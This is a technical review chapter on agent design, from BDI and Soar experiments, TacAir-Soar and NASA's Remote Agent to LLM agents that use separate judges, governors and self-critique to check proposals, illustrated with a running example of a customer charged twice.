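A designer choosing between a bold and a cautious agent needs to know in advance how fast the world will change. Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive agent instead used the test described earlier, which compares the distance to the agent's current target with an estimate based on how many new holes have appeared.

When planning carried no penalty, the adaptive agent was more effective than the other two at every rate of change. As the penalty grew, its advantage over the bold agent nearly disappeared, but the adaptive agent took far fewer steps to achieve a similar score. This matters for a battery-powered robot, or for any agent whose actions cost money.

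The adaptive agent became less committed to its plans as the world changed faster, as expected. It also became less committed as planning took longer, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that an agent should think less often when thinking takes more time. Schut and Wooldridge's explanation is that more can change while the agent is planning, so the finished plan goes out of date sooner.

These experiments are good evidence about commitment because the agents differed in little else. But in the simplified version of Tileworld, the agent always knew where every hole was, and walking to the wrong one only wasted time. The experiments therefore cannot show how much extra caution is justified when a mistake does more harm, as an unnecessary refund would.

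### How far from the best possible decisions?

Comparing bold, cautious and adaptive agents shows which of the three is best, but all three could be poor. In *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, Simari and Parsons tried to compare a BDI agent with the best possible one. They described Tileworld as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model that lists every state of the world and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A program can use this model to calculate the best action in every state in advance.

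The difficulty is the number of states. On an *n* × *n* grid, the agent can be on any of *n*² squares, and each square may or may not contain a hole, which gives

*n*² × 2^(*n*²)

states. A 4 × 4 grid has about a million, a 5 × 5 grid has 839 million, and a 7 × 7 grid has more than 10¹⁶. Simari and Parsons could not solve the larger grids exactly, so they tried approximations. One considered only the three closest holes. Another covered a 7 × 7 area with four overlapping 4 × 4 grids, took the best action for each, and chose the most promising of the four.

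On a 7 × 7 grid, the best approximation beat the BDI agent, even when planning took the BDI agent no time. On a 20 × 20 grid, the BDI agent was much better at low rates of change and never worse at high ones, although each plan now took it two steps.

The result on the large grid is weaker evidence for commitment than it first appears, because some of the BDI agent's advantage must have come from better information. It could see all 400 squares, while the rival with the overlapping grids could see only three squares in any direction, and the other rival ignored all but three holes. The comparison does support a practical argument for BDI agents, which is that they can still choose a goal and plan for that goal alone in worlds far too large for anyone to calculate the best action in every state. Where that calculation is feasible, or nearly so, the BDI agent performs somewhat worse.

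### When learned rules slow an agent down

An agent can also think less by remembering the results of earlier thinking, as Soar does when chunking turns the reasoning in a substate into a new rule. Chunking may not reduce the total computation, because Soar has to check every rule's conditions against working memory, even if the rule turns out not to apply.

Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, ran Soar on eight tasks before and after chunking. They separately measured how many fewer actions Soar's rules performed and how the time per action changed. Multiplying the two effects gives the overall speedup in matching, and a figure below 1 means Soar became slower.

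| Task | Rules learned | Reduction in actions | Change in speed per action | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.59 times | 0.89 | 10.27 |
| Water jug | 11 | 9.13 times | 0.57 | 5.22 |
| Monkey and bananas | 4 | 6.20 times | 0.83 | 5.16 |
| Farmer | 14 | 11.09 times | 0.45 | 5.04 |
| Eight-puzzle | 11 | 6.53 times | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Grid | 14 | 13.54 times | 0.06 | 0.85 |
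| Two queens | 3 | 5.21 times | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Magic square | 5 | 6.59 times | 0.04 | 0.25 |

Learning reduced the number of actions in every task, but total matching time rose in four of them. In the magic-square task, five new rules made each action about 25 times slower, so Soar took four times as long as before.

The slowdown came from the kind of rule, not the number of rules. Suppose a rule looks for a route of ten connections on a map where each point connects to three others. To find every match, Soar has to extend each partial route in three ways at each step, which can produce 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, ten-connection routes. Such a rule can be very slow to check even if it looks short and sensible to a programmer.

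Tambe and colleagues solved this by restricting how programmers could represent a task, so that the work of matching a learned rule could grow only in proportion to the rule's size. The restriction makes some tasks more awkward to describe. They also point out that rules requiring excessive work to match were rare, affecting only these four tasks out of several dozen in Soar's history. Still, without the restriction, nobody could guarantee that a Soar agent would respond as quickly after learning as before.

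Steven Minton took a different approach with PRODIGY, a planning system that learned rules for choosing, rejecting or preferring options during its search. Soar adds each chunk without asking whether it will be worth having. PRODIGY treated a new rule as a proposal and estimated its utility:

utility = (average saving × frequency of use) − average cost of checking

Suppose a rule saves 50 milliseconds when it applies, applies once in every 20 checks, and takes 4 milliseconds to check. Its utility is 50 × 0.05 − 4, or −1.5 milliseconds per check, so PRODIGY would discard it even though it helps when it applies. PRODIGY estimated the saving from the problem that had produced the rule, and measured the other two quantities as it solved more problems.

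Minton tested PRODIGY on randomly generated problems in stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling work in a machine shop, and reported the results in 1990. Learning made the planner faster, and discarding rules with negative utility was an important part of the gain. But the utility estimates could be wrong because rules interact, so a useless rule could be credited with savings that came from a useful one. PRODIGY also used domain-specific knowledge to simplify its rules, and Minton did not measure how much of the gain came from that. COMPOSER, a later system built on the same planner, replaced PRODIGY's utility estimates with a statistical test on randomly drawn training problems to decide which rules to add.

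The Soar and PRODIGY experiments measured speed, not whether a learned rule gives correct advice in new situations.

### TacAir-Soar in military exercises

The largest field test of Soar was of TacAir-Soar, a system of more than 5,000 rules that flew simulated military aircraft. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that the system could fly most of the missions that the US military flies in fixed-wing aircraft. In the 1997 exercise Synthetic Theater of War, TacAir-Soar flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft for 48 hours straight, about 700 flights in total.

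Reports of a smaller exercise, RoadRunner '98, give more detail on how the agents behaved. US Air Force pilots in flight simulators trained for five days alongside aircraft flown by TacAir-Soar. In *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises*, Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison count more than 200 flights by the software. Nielsen had co-founded the company that was bringing TacAir-Soar into military use, but the paper openly describes what went wrong.

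For the first two days, the TacAir-Soar aircraft shot down more enemies than the human trainees did, although the aircraft's job was to attack airfields and air defences. The trainees who were supposed to protect them were not doing so, and the software kept abandoning its main mission to defend itself. By the end of the week, the trainees had improved and the simulated aircraft almost always reached their targets. The agents' results improved because the trainees did, which is one reason a success rate from an exercise is weak evidence about an agent's design.

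Flying next to people also exposed faults that earlier observers had missed, such as jerky corrections. In a later demonstration, *Coyote '98*, a TacAir-Soar wingman drifted out of its human leader's sight after the leader gave imprecise instructions. The leader ordered a turn, but the software did not recognise the order as routine, so it asked for an authentication code and kept flying in the same direction until it got one. Military procedure required this check, which is an example of an agent judging an instruction before carrying it out. The check also delayed the turn that would have brought the two aircraft back together.

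Beard, Nielsen and Kiessel, also from TacAir-Soar's developer, write that simulated forces in general can contain a great deal of expert knowledge and still perform badly in complex simulations because they lack common sense. In training, this poor performance can teach people the wrong lessons.

To let overseers check the agents' decisions, the developers linked the rules to the military doctrine, documents and expert interviews behind them, and let people inspect the decision process during a run. Military experts also wanted a better view of what had gone into each decision, so the developers added a Situational Awareness Panel, which displayed an agent's understanding of the situation next to the decisions it led to. If an aircraft turns away from its target, the rule that fired may be correct while the agent's belief about a nearby enemy is wrong, so an overseer needs to see both.

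Nielsen and colleagues do not report comparing TacAir-Soar with a version that lacked Soar's separate proposals and preferences. The exercises therefore show that an agent with this separation could do a large and varied job and that experts could examine its decisions, but not how much the separation contributed.

The same limit applies to fielded systems in the Procedural Reasoning System family. Australian defence researchers used its successor, dMARS, to simulate fighter pilots in a program called SWARMM, which helped them compare air-combat tactics. SWARMM separated the pilots' reasoning from the aircraft's physics and divided that reasoning into understanding the situation, assessing it, choosing a tactic and carrying it out. The plans were diagrams, so real pilots could read them and point out mistakes. This is evidence that experts who do not program can review a plan library, though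 it does not measure how many mistakes they caught.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA let an AI system called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a space probe 100 million kilometres or so from Earth. Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998) describe the design in *Remote Agent*. It divided the work between three main parts:

- **The planner** took goals for the mission, such as running the ion engine or photographing asteroids for navigation, and produced a schedule that fitted the probe's limits on time and power. Making a plan could take hours on the probe's slow computer.
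- **The executive** carried out the schedule. It broke each activity into detailed commands, sent them at the right time and responded quickly when something went wrong.
- **The fault-diagnosis system**, called Livingstone, compared sensor readings with a model of how the hardware should behave. It worked out which component had probably failed and suggested repairs to the executive.

The executive could act within the limits that the rest of the flight software allowed. The planner could not command the hardware, and Livingstone could only recommend a repair.

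NASA tested these parts with simulated faults. In one test, the camera appeared to be stuck on. The executive tried to switch it off. When this kept failing, it abandoned the current plan and requested a new one from the planner in which the camera stayed on. In other tests, Remote Agent restored an electronics unit by resetting it, ignored a sensor that was giving false readings, and switched to a way of steering that did not need a stuck thruster. Like the robot Milou, it first tried a quick repair and reconsidered the whole plan only if that failed.

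On the second day, Remote Agent failed to turn off the ion engine when its plan required it. Engineers on the ground noticed, stopped the experiment and traced the problem to the executive. Two of its threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time, were each waiting for a signal from the other.

The underlying mistake was a missing lock around a few lines of code. A thread would check whether an event had happened and, if not, start waiting for a signal. If another thread sent the signal between the check and the wait, the first thread missed it and waited forever. The fault required such exact timing that it had never appeared in ground tests, despite thousands of opportunities.

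The plan was right and the hardware was working. Livingstone did not help, because it diagnosed faults in the probe's hardware, not in the executive. Only the people on the ground could notice that an expected action had not taken place. The team ran a shorter test later that week, and Remote Agent met the experiment's remaining objectives. In the example of the customer charged twice, the equivalent failure would be a judge that correctly approves the cancellation of charge B and a program that never sends it.

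NASA researchers had found this kind of mistake two years earlier. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, 2000) describes how they translated part of the executive by hand into a form that a model checker could explore. The checker revealed five errors in how threads worked together, and the developers agreed that testing would not have found them. The fault in flight had the same structure as one of the five, but it was in a neighbouring part of the executive that the researchers had not checked.

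The deadlock occurred inside the executive, so it is not evidence that separating planning from execution caused the failure. It illustrates a risk in any design whose parts run at the same time, because they need extra code to signal each other, and that code can fail even when each part does its own job correctly. A simple loop that finishes one step before starting the next would not have had this fault, but it could not have kept controlling the probe while it spent hours on a new plan.

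Muscettola and colleagues were also concerned that the parts could disagree. The planner, the executive and Livingstone each had its own description of the spacecraft, in a form suited to its work. Engineers had to describe some hardware more than once, and the descriptions could become inconsistent. If the planner allowed ten minutes for a device to warm up and the executive waited for twenty, the planner could produce a schedule that was valid by its own model but that the executive could not complete on time.

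## How much of the old designs LLM agents have taken over

Many LLM agents now have memories, plans and records of their actions, so they superficially resemble the classical systems. Detailed comparisons show that rules that let one part overrule another are much rarer than the parts themselves.

### CoALA's decision cycle

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) was the first influential attempt to describe LLM agents in the terms of Soar and its relatives. Its framework, CoALA, starts from an analogy between language models and production rules. A production rule can turn a string *X* into *X* followed by *Y*. A language model does something similar with a prompt, but it assigns a probability to each possible continuation and samples one. In this analogy, the model is like an enormous set of rules that nobody can read, and like Soar's rules, it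 needs a control procedure to determine which outputs take effect.

CoALA divides each cycle into proposing actions, evaluating them, selecting one and executing it. Writing to long-term memory counts as an action, as does changing the outside world. Sumers and colleagues consider it especially risky to let an agent rewrite its own code, because the changes could introduce bugs or subvert the designers' intentions. The shopping assistant in their example can add to its memory of past conversations but can only read the inventory and its own code.

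They applied the framework to five agents:

| Agent | Task | Decision steps |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan | Controls a kitchen robot with 551 fixed skills | Evaluate |
| ReAct | Uses websites, text games and Wikipedia | Propose |
| Voyager | Plays Minecraft and writes its own skills as code | Propose |
| Generative Agents | Plays characters in a simulated world | Propose |
| Tree of Thoughts | Solves puzzles by searching through partial solutions | Propose, evaluate, select |

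SayCan scored every skill on a fixed list, so it did not need to propose any. Only Tree of Thoughts both generated and compared its own options, and its only external action was to submit an answer.

CoALA also simplifies Soar. It gives each candidate a value and then selects one, which it can do, for example, by highest value, weighted random choice or majority vote. This is closer to ACT-R's utilities than to Soar's preferences. The selection step can reject every candidate and ask for new ones, but the framework has no dedicated mechanism for a prohibition that overrides all other considerations. In the example of the customer charged twice, a designer who followed CoALA might give "refund B" a low score instead of forbidding it.

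Sumers and colleagues would count a proposing prompt and an evaluating prompt as one agent if each was designed for the other. By that standard, many agents with a "separate" judge are single agents that evaluate their own proposals. Sumers and colleagues also list the lack of ways to involve people among the field's unsolved problems. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) still describes human oversight as a question that CoALA leaves open.

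### The missing commitment step

Wray and colleagues look for "cognitive design patterns", which are solutions that recur in several architectures even when the code differs. In one three-stage pattern for making commitments, the agent generates candidates, commits to one, and later reconsiders it. Reconsidering can mean keeping the choice, making it a candidate again or removing it. In Soar, the stages are proposing, selecting and retracting an operator. In a BDI system, they are desire, intention and reconsideration.

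A ReAct agent does not store its commitments separately. Suppose it writes, "I will refund A once the customer confirms the card." That sentence is only text in the model's context. If charge B lapses before the customer replies, the scaffold has no stored commitment to compare with the new record, so stopping the refund depends on the model detecting the change.

Wray and colleagues find several classical patterns in LLM agents, including long-term memories and the division of goals into subgoals. They report that most developers have not yet adopted another pattern, reconsideration. They predict that it would help, because chat models tend to continue in the direction of their earlier text and do not reliably withdraw a conclusion when new facts undermine it. They did not test this prediction. Some scaffolds can redirect an agent by deleting old text from its context, but the agent then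 loses the information in that text.

Asking a model to check its previous answer is a partial substitute for classical reconsideration. Wray and colleagues treat this as a new pattern, because the check can be as unreliable as the answer. The agent might then need to check the check, with no obvious place to stop. Classical reconsideration could also give wrong results, but it followed a fixed procedure that an overseer could inspect.

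The other pattern Wray and colleagues consider underused is storing the results of reasoning for immediate reuse, as Soar does through chunking. The LLM agent ExpeL stores general lessons in ordinary language but needs a separate training stage to learn them. Reflexion, another LLM agent, saves lessons from failed attempts, but these help mainly when it retries the same task. Wray and colleagues expect agents that store more lessons to slow down, as learned rules slowed Soar.

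The list of patterns in LLM agents is deliberately inclusive and does not distinguish complete copies from partial ones. A system that only stores a plan could therefore appear to have adopted the same idea as one that also enforces it.

### Parts without authority

In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) graded how deeply LLM agents had adopted each mechanism. They compared ten classical families, including Soar, ACT-R and BDI, with two groups of modern systems. One group was eight general runtimes, such as LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK, which developers use to build scaffolds. The other was 42 specialised pieces of work, mostly research prototypes. The review covers work up to 26 July 2026.

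We gave each match one of four codes for its relation to the classical mechanism. The strongest is documented descent, where the modern source names the older architecture as its model. The others are a matching structure, a different solution to the same problem, and a resemblance with no evidence of borrowing.

A second code, from D0 to D4, records depth. The examples here apply it to an intention to refund charge A:

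| Depth | What the system must have | Example |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | A similar idea or label | The prompt mentions "intentions" |
| D1 | A function the agent can call | The model can call "save plan" |
| D2 | Explicit stored state | The scaffold stores "refund A" as an active intention |
| D3 | A trigger that automatically changes what happens | When B lapses, the scaffold suspends the refund |
| D4 | Experience that changes later control | After several lapses, the scaffold learns to recheck such refunds sooner |

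Nine of the ten families reached D3 or D4 in at least one specialised system. The exception was Hearsay-II, where different experts added to a shared partial solution. It reached only D2. But these codes describe the deepest example Fan and Lan found, not typical practice.

General runtimes provide parts such as stored state, approval steps and ways to pass work between agents, but they usually leave the developer to decide what those parts control. For example, a checkpoint lets an agent resume after an interruption but, unlike a Soar impasse, does not identify why the agent was stuck. Passing a refund to another agent does not create a BDI commitment unless the runtime also records why the refund is still needed and what would end the commitment. Fan and Lan conclude that systems often stop at D2 because the stored information has no authority, not because it is missing.

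Different LLM agents have taken over different parts of Soar's impasse mechanism. PALADIN classifies tool errors and chooses a recovery based on the type. Shepherd can return to an earlier point in a run and try a different branch. Reflexion learns from failed attempts. None of the systems in the review combines, as Soar does, a named impasse, a protected workspace for resolving it, a controlled way to return the result, and a new rule that records when the result applies.

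The protected workspace matters because a recovery can do harm if the diagnosis is wrong. Suppose the support agent cancels B, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. If the agent assumes the cancellation failed and immediately refunds A, the customer pays nothing. In a protected workspace, the agent could plan the recovery and check B's status before changing anything.

Fan and Lan give three reasons why LLM agents have the parts of the old designs but lack the connections between them. Developers build memory, tools and evaluation as separate, replaceable components, so a warning from one often cannot interrupt another. Agents tend to store plans and lessons as ordinary text, whose meaning depends on how the model reads it later, whereas classical architectures gave operators and intentions fixed types. Finally, evaluations reward a better memory or scheduler more readily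 than better connections, which are harder to measure.

Their proposed remedy is to make authority explicit:

*p*ₜ = LLM(*w*ₜ, *i*ₜ, *q*ₜ)

*a*ₜ = *G*(*x*ₜ, *p*ₜ)

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ₊₁)

At step *t*, the language model reads the working information *w*ₜ, the active intention *i*ₜ and any failure *q*ₜ the agent is handling, then returns a proposal *p*ₜ. A governor *G* uses the agent's full stored state *x*ₜ to choose an authorised action *a*ₜ. The function *T* then updates the state using the action and the observed outcome *o*ₜ₊₁. In the support agent, the governor could reject a refund because the state showed only one live charge, even if the model gave a persuasive explanation.

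Many runtimes already have most of *x* and *T*. According to Fan and Lan, *G* is often implicit in the application's code, or the developer gives its job to another model call, which can accept wrong proposals.

Fan and Lan initially identified six combinations of classical mechanisms that no modern system seemed to have. They dropped one after finding GraSP, which arranges an agent's skills in a graph and checks conditions before and after each skill. GraSP tries a limited number of repairs and, if those fail, makes a new plan or falls back on ReAct. The other five combinations are missing from the literature they reviewed, but an overlooked or newer system could have any of them.

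The codes are also provisional. A single person assigned them, and Fan and Lan do not claim that a second coder would agree. They do not claim that deeper adoption makes agents more reliable either, but they suggest an experiment that could help settle this. The agent would still store and log its intention, but the intention would no longer control its actions. If performance did not change, that control would have added nothing on those tasks.

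"Taken over" is often too strong, because most of the matches are similar solutions with no documentation that the newer design came from the older one. The similarities suggest that designers have faced some of the same problems, but not that the older research helped them.

### Borrowed templates or automatic search

*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) argues for borrowing more deliberately. Its "agent template" is a graph without loops, in which each node is a language model or a tool and each connection carries one node's output to another. In the template for Tree of Thoughts, one model generates partial solutions, another evaluates them, and a classical search algorithm selects which to extend.

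A more elaborate example is the Modular Agentic Planner, whose six modules are based on ideas about how the brain's prefrontal cortex works. One module proposes actions, another monitors for errors and a third predicts the next state. Liu and colleagues report strong results on planning tests such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

They argue that there are too many possible designs to try them all, and that fields such as healthcare rarely have enough data to compare even a reasonable number. Established algorithms also have known strengths, which might carry over to agents built on them. In one preliminary experiment, two LLM agents tried to guess a hidden number code. The first always acted as though its current guess about the code was right, while the second would try a code that could not be correct when doing so would reveal useful information. The second did better, as the theory behind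 the two algorithms predicts. This result supports the argument, but it comes from a single small game.

The alternative is to let a program generate designs, test them and keep the ones that score best. ADAS and AFlow, two of the systems in Fan and Lan's review, search through agents or workflows written as code. An automatic search can find arrangements that no designer would have considered, and it does not depend on the assumption that a structure built for older programs suits a language model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge some of the evidence for this view, noting that many templates for dividing problems into parts predate reasoning models, which can often divide a problem without being told to.

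They reply that classical designs would still be good starting points for a search, and that the search would probably end up with something similar. They compare this with neural networks, where designers gradually settled on a small set of building blocks. Starting from classical designs is sensible, but the claim that a search would end up with something similar is only a prediction by analogy.

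Whether the search preserves reliability and oversight depends largely on what it measures. If the test cases contain very few pending charges, a gate that blocks refunds of pending charges would add computation but barely change the score, so the search might discard it. To prevent this, a designer would have to make the gate a fixed requirement or include enough pending charges that removing the gate would clearly lower the score.

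Borrowing a template would not guarantee that an evaluator can block an action either. Liu and colleagues define a template by which modules run, in what order and with what inputs. This definition can therefore describe separations of time, information and mechanism, but it does not cover the power to block.

### Language models inside classical agents

Designers can also keep the classical architecture, with its rules of authority, and add a language model to it. The model's role can be quite narrow. *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models* (Wray, Kirk and Laird, 2024) used a model to turn a description of a class of problems into a semi-formal specification, which an existing reasoning system could then use to solve them.

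Laird, Wray and colleagues, in *Proposal for Cognitive Architecture and Transformer Integration*, suggest giving Soar a new memory based on a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It would learn from the agent's own experience and predict what might happen next. Its predictions would arrive in a separate buffer, and Soar's rules would determine how the agent uses them. A support agent could then distinguish a prediction that B had settled from a payment record showing that it had. The separate buffer addresses a weakness of Soar's single working memory, but the paper does not test the design.

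*Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a Soar agent that could check a language model's answers against its knowledge of the current situation, or ask a person, before acting on them. The project had done little to connect a model to that particular agent, so this too is mainly a plan.

The language model has a larger role in *NL2GenSym* (2025), where it writes the Soar rules. A generator model reads a description of a puzzle about measuring water with jugs and writes rules for solving it. A second model criticises the rules and suggests improvements, and Soar runs the rules. The system saves the best rules from these runs as examples for later attempts.

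Running the rules is a useful test because a broken rule won't solve the puzzle, however fluently the model explains it. But the model is writing the rules that Soar will use to judge proposals. If it wrote rules for the shop and omitted the ban on refunding pending charges, the rules could still pass every test without a pending charge, and Soar would then follow the incomplete rules.

Fan and Lan describe a BDI hybrid with a similar division of work. A rule-based controller keeps the beliefs, goals and plans explicit, and language models supply some of the components. The controller selects plans and verifies them before execution. It also holds the commitments, so the model cannot drop one just by writing something different in its next response.

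Two other systems in their review are less complete. Cognitive Control Architecture, intended for security-sensitive tasks, keeps a graph of what the agent is supposed to do. If the agent deviates from it, an adjudicator can authorise an intervention. Devil's Advocate prompts a model to reflect before and after acting and lets it backtrack, but has no lasting intention with authority over the model. Fan and Lan also list LLM-ACTR, which combines a language model with ACT-R, as one of the few explicit links between the two traditions.

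These hybrids show that a language model can work inside a classical controller. Testing whether the controller makes an agent more reliable would require comparing that agent with one that has the same model, tools and task knowledge but isn't bound by the controller's decisions. Otherwise, good results could be due to the model, handwritten plans or a task that happens to suit the system.

### A robot that checks the model's goals

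One Soar project includes a useful comparison. *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated office robot, built in Soar, that learned new tasks from several sources of knowledge. *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2024) presents STARS, a later method in which the agent examines a language model's suggestions before using them.

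Suppose the robot finds a mug in the dish rack. It asks GPT-3 to describe where the mug should end up, and gets several answers. One might be that the mug is in the cupboard and the cupboard is closed. The robot simulates using each answer to check whether it can understand the sentence, see every object mentioned and move the objects as required. If an answer fails, the robot tells GPT-3 why, for example that it cannot see a cabinet, and asks for new answers.

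GPT-4 then chooses the most reasonable of the remaining goals. In some versions, a person also approves or rejects the choice. Finally, the agent plans how to reach the goal and moves the robot. The language models can propose and compare goals but cannot send commands to the robot's arm.

Kirk and colleagues tested the method on tidying a kitchen with 35 objects, putting away 15 groceries and clearing 12 objects from an office desk. The table gives the percentage of the user's preferred outcomes that the robot achieved without help from a person.

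| Version | Kitchen | Groceries | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompting method | 52.5% | 66.7% | 35.7% |
| More answers from GPT-3 | 50.0% | 66.7% | 21.4% |
| More answers, and GPT-4 chooses | 40.0% | 66.7% | 21.4% |
| More answers, with checks and repairs | 77.5% | 77.8% | 64.3% |
| More answers, with checks and repairs, and GPT-4 chooses | 77.5% | 94.4% | 92.9% |

Generating more answers did not help by itself, and neither did asking GPT-4 to choose among unchecked ones. Once the agent had checked and repaired the answers, having GPT-4 choose among them improved the results in two of the three tasks. In the kitchen, GPT-4 lacked information that affected the right choice, such as the fact that the dishes on the table were dirty. When Kirk and colleagues supplied this information, the robot achieved 92.5%.

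The checks mattered partly because so many proposals were unusable. More than 70% of GPT-3's answers for the kitchen, 58% for the groceries and 85% for the office were impossible for the robot to act on. GPT-3 is now a very old model, and a current one would probably make fewer such mistakes, leaving less for the checks to improve.

The experiment also does not show how much of the improvement came from rejecting bad answers and how much from asking for better ones. Adding checks and repairs to the version in which GPT-4 chose roughly doubled the amount of text the models processed in the kitchen task and tripled it in the office. Some of the improvement may have come from these extra attempts. Kirk and colleagues ran most versions only once, although ten runs of the full method varied by only about two percentage points. The Soar agent controlled the robot in every version, so the results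 are evidence for checking proposals but not for separating execution.

The checks test whether the robot can achieve a goal, not whether the goal is right. An equivalent check in the shop would reject "refund B" while B was pending. But it would accept "cancel B and refund A", because the agent can do both, even though the customer would then pay nothing.

Kirk and colleagues therefore gave the final judgment to a person in some versions. With a person's help, the robot achieved every preferred outcome with or without the checks, but the checks reduced the number of words the person needed from 403 to 127 in the kitchen, from 92 to 44 for the groceries and from 184 to 60 in the office. Most of the time, the person only had to answer yes or no, because the agent had already removed the suggestions it could not use. The person also accepted a larger share of the goals they saw, 69% instead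 of 33% in the kitchen.

When the person later asked for the same task, the robot completed it from a two-word instruction without querying a language model, because Soar had stored what it learned.

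## Experiments on a separate judge for LLM proposals

Kirk and colleagues used a Soar agent to check a language model's goals. Most designers have no such checker, so they often use a language model as the judge, and the easiest choice is the model that made the proposal. Experiments in 2023 and 2024 suggested that using a model to judge its own proposals would not work.

### The early case against self-criticism

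*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made their answers worse by trying. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argued the same about planning. Many researchers had expected self-criticism to work because checking a solution is often easier than finding one, but Kambhampati and colleagues doubted that this applies to language models. If a model produces plans by retrieving something similar from its training, there is no reason to expect checking to be easier for it.

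One test was graph colouring, in which connected points must have different colours. GPT-4 was bad at producing colourings and no better at checking them. Letting it criticise its own answers and try again made the results worse, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

The results were better for Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that self-criticism raised GPT-4's accuracy from 40% to 55%. Feedback from a perfect checker raised it to 87%, a gain about three times as large. In a disguised version of the puzzle, with misleading names for the actions, self-criticism lowered accuracy from 4% to 0%.

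Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the judge should be outside the model. Their design, LLM-Modulo, is a loop:

1. The model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. A set of outside critics tests the plan. Each critic covers one aspect, and where possible it is a sound checker.
3. If a critic finds a fault, its criticism goes back to the model, which proposes another plan.
4. The loop ends when every critic accepts.

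In the example of the customer charged twice, one critic could apply the rule against refunding pending charges, and another could check that the customer pays exactly once. As with every sound checker, any guarantee comes from the critics, but the loop can find a correct plan only if the model eventually proposes one.

The model can also help people write the task descriptions that the critics use. Kambhampati and colleagues want people to check and refine these descriptions first, because a critic with a wrong description would enforce the wrong rules.

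### A critique that checks every action

Using models from October 2024, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) that the early conclusion was too strong. In their main Blocksworld test, Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed a plan, then judged it in a separate call that contained only the problem, its rules and the plan. If the model rejected the plan, the next prompt included the failed plan and the critique. This process allowed up to ten rounds of criticism.

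Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 85.5%. It reached 89.3% when the model judged each plan five times and took the majority verdict. Replacing the model's own criticism with a perfect checker gave 91.5%, and the remaining failures occurred because the model didn't propose a correct plan in time.

The critique prompt included the puzzle's formal rules and told the model to look up the preconditions of each action in the plan, check that they held, and write down the resulting state. Picking up a block, for instance, requires that the hand is empty, the block is on the table and nothing is on top of it. At the end, the model had to state that the plan was correct, that it was wrong, or that it did not reach the goal.

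Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the prompt one after another, using 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks. In every version, about 56% of the first plans were correct. The table shows the accuracy after criticism and revision.

| Critique prompt | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full prompt with worked examples, majority of five critiques | 84.6% |
| Same prompt, one critique | 79.7% |
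| Without worked examples | 79.5% |
| Also without the formal rules | 74.4% |
| Also without the three-step instruction | 64.0% |
| Also without the instruction to verify each action | 57.5% |

With the last prompt, which only asked the model to evaluate the plan by reasoning through it, self-criticism was almost useless. This may partly explain the disagreement with the earlier studies, although the models and worked examples also differed.

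The same steps could catch a mistake that checking only preconditions would miss. Suppose the support agent plans to cancel charge B and then refund charge A. Both actions satisfy their preconditions, but a judge that wrote down the state after each one would see that the customer had paid nothing.

Self-criticism fell further short of a perfect checker in other tests. On a separate test set with three to seven blocks, it reached 79.5% accuracy, against 92.7% with the perfect checker. On a harder set of navigation puzzles, it raised accuracy only from 39.7% to 43.5%, against 52.3% with the perfect checker. The judge mostly erred by accepting wrong plans and very rarely rejected correct ones, the opposite of GPT-4's pattern in graph colouring.

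Self-criticism worked best here on puzzles with rules explicit enough for ordinary code to check, and Bohnet and colleagues used such code to score the plans. The method is therefore most useful where someone can state the rules in words but nobody has programmed them. It helps less with a policy such as "be generous to loyal customers", which has no list of preconditions.

### Judges that share the proposer's mistakes

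Medical images are a harder case because the judge has to look at the same picture as the proposer. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small models that read both images and text on five sets of questions about medical images. Each model answered the questions and then judged its own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

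To test whether the judges were just lenient, Jin and colleagues also had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had written them. Their analysis adjusted for some judges accepting more answers than others and some models' errors being more convincing. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. A judge that accepts half of the other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32, and about 90% at 8.53.

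Even when a model answered the question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time. A loop of five rounds corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the cases that had started wrong, depending on the dataset. In 66.9% to 96.0% of those cases, the models ended up giving and accepting a wrong answer.

Replacing the general verdict with a specific test, as the Blocksworld prompt did, worked better. For example, if the first answer placed a shadow in the left lung and a second attempt placed it in the right, the judge's question could be limited to which side the shadow was on. A fresh call that had seen neither answer would then answer it from the image. In a first test, this check caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the judge had accepted, but it also overturned 12.1% of the correct ones. A more developed version, MirageCheck, had a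 false acceptance rate 14.6 percentage points lower than the best method that only hid the answer.

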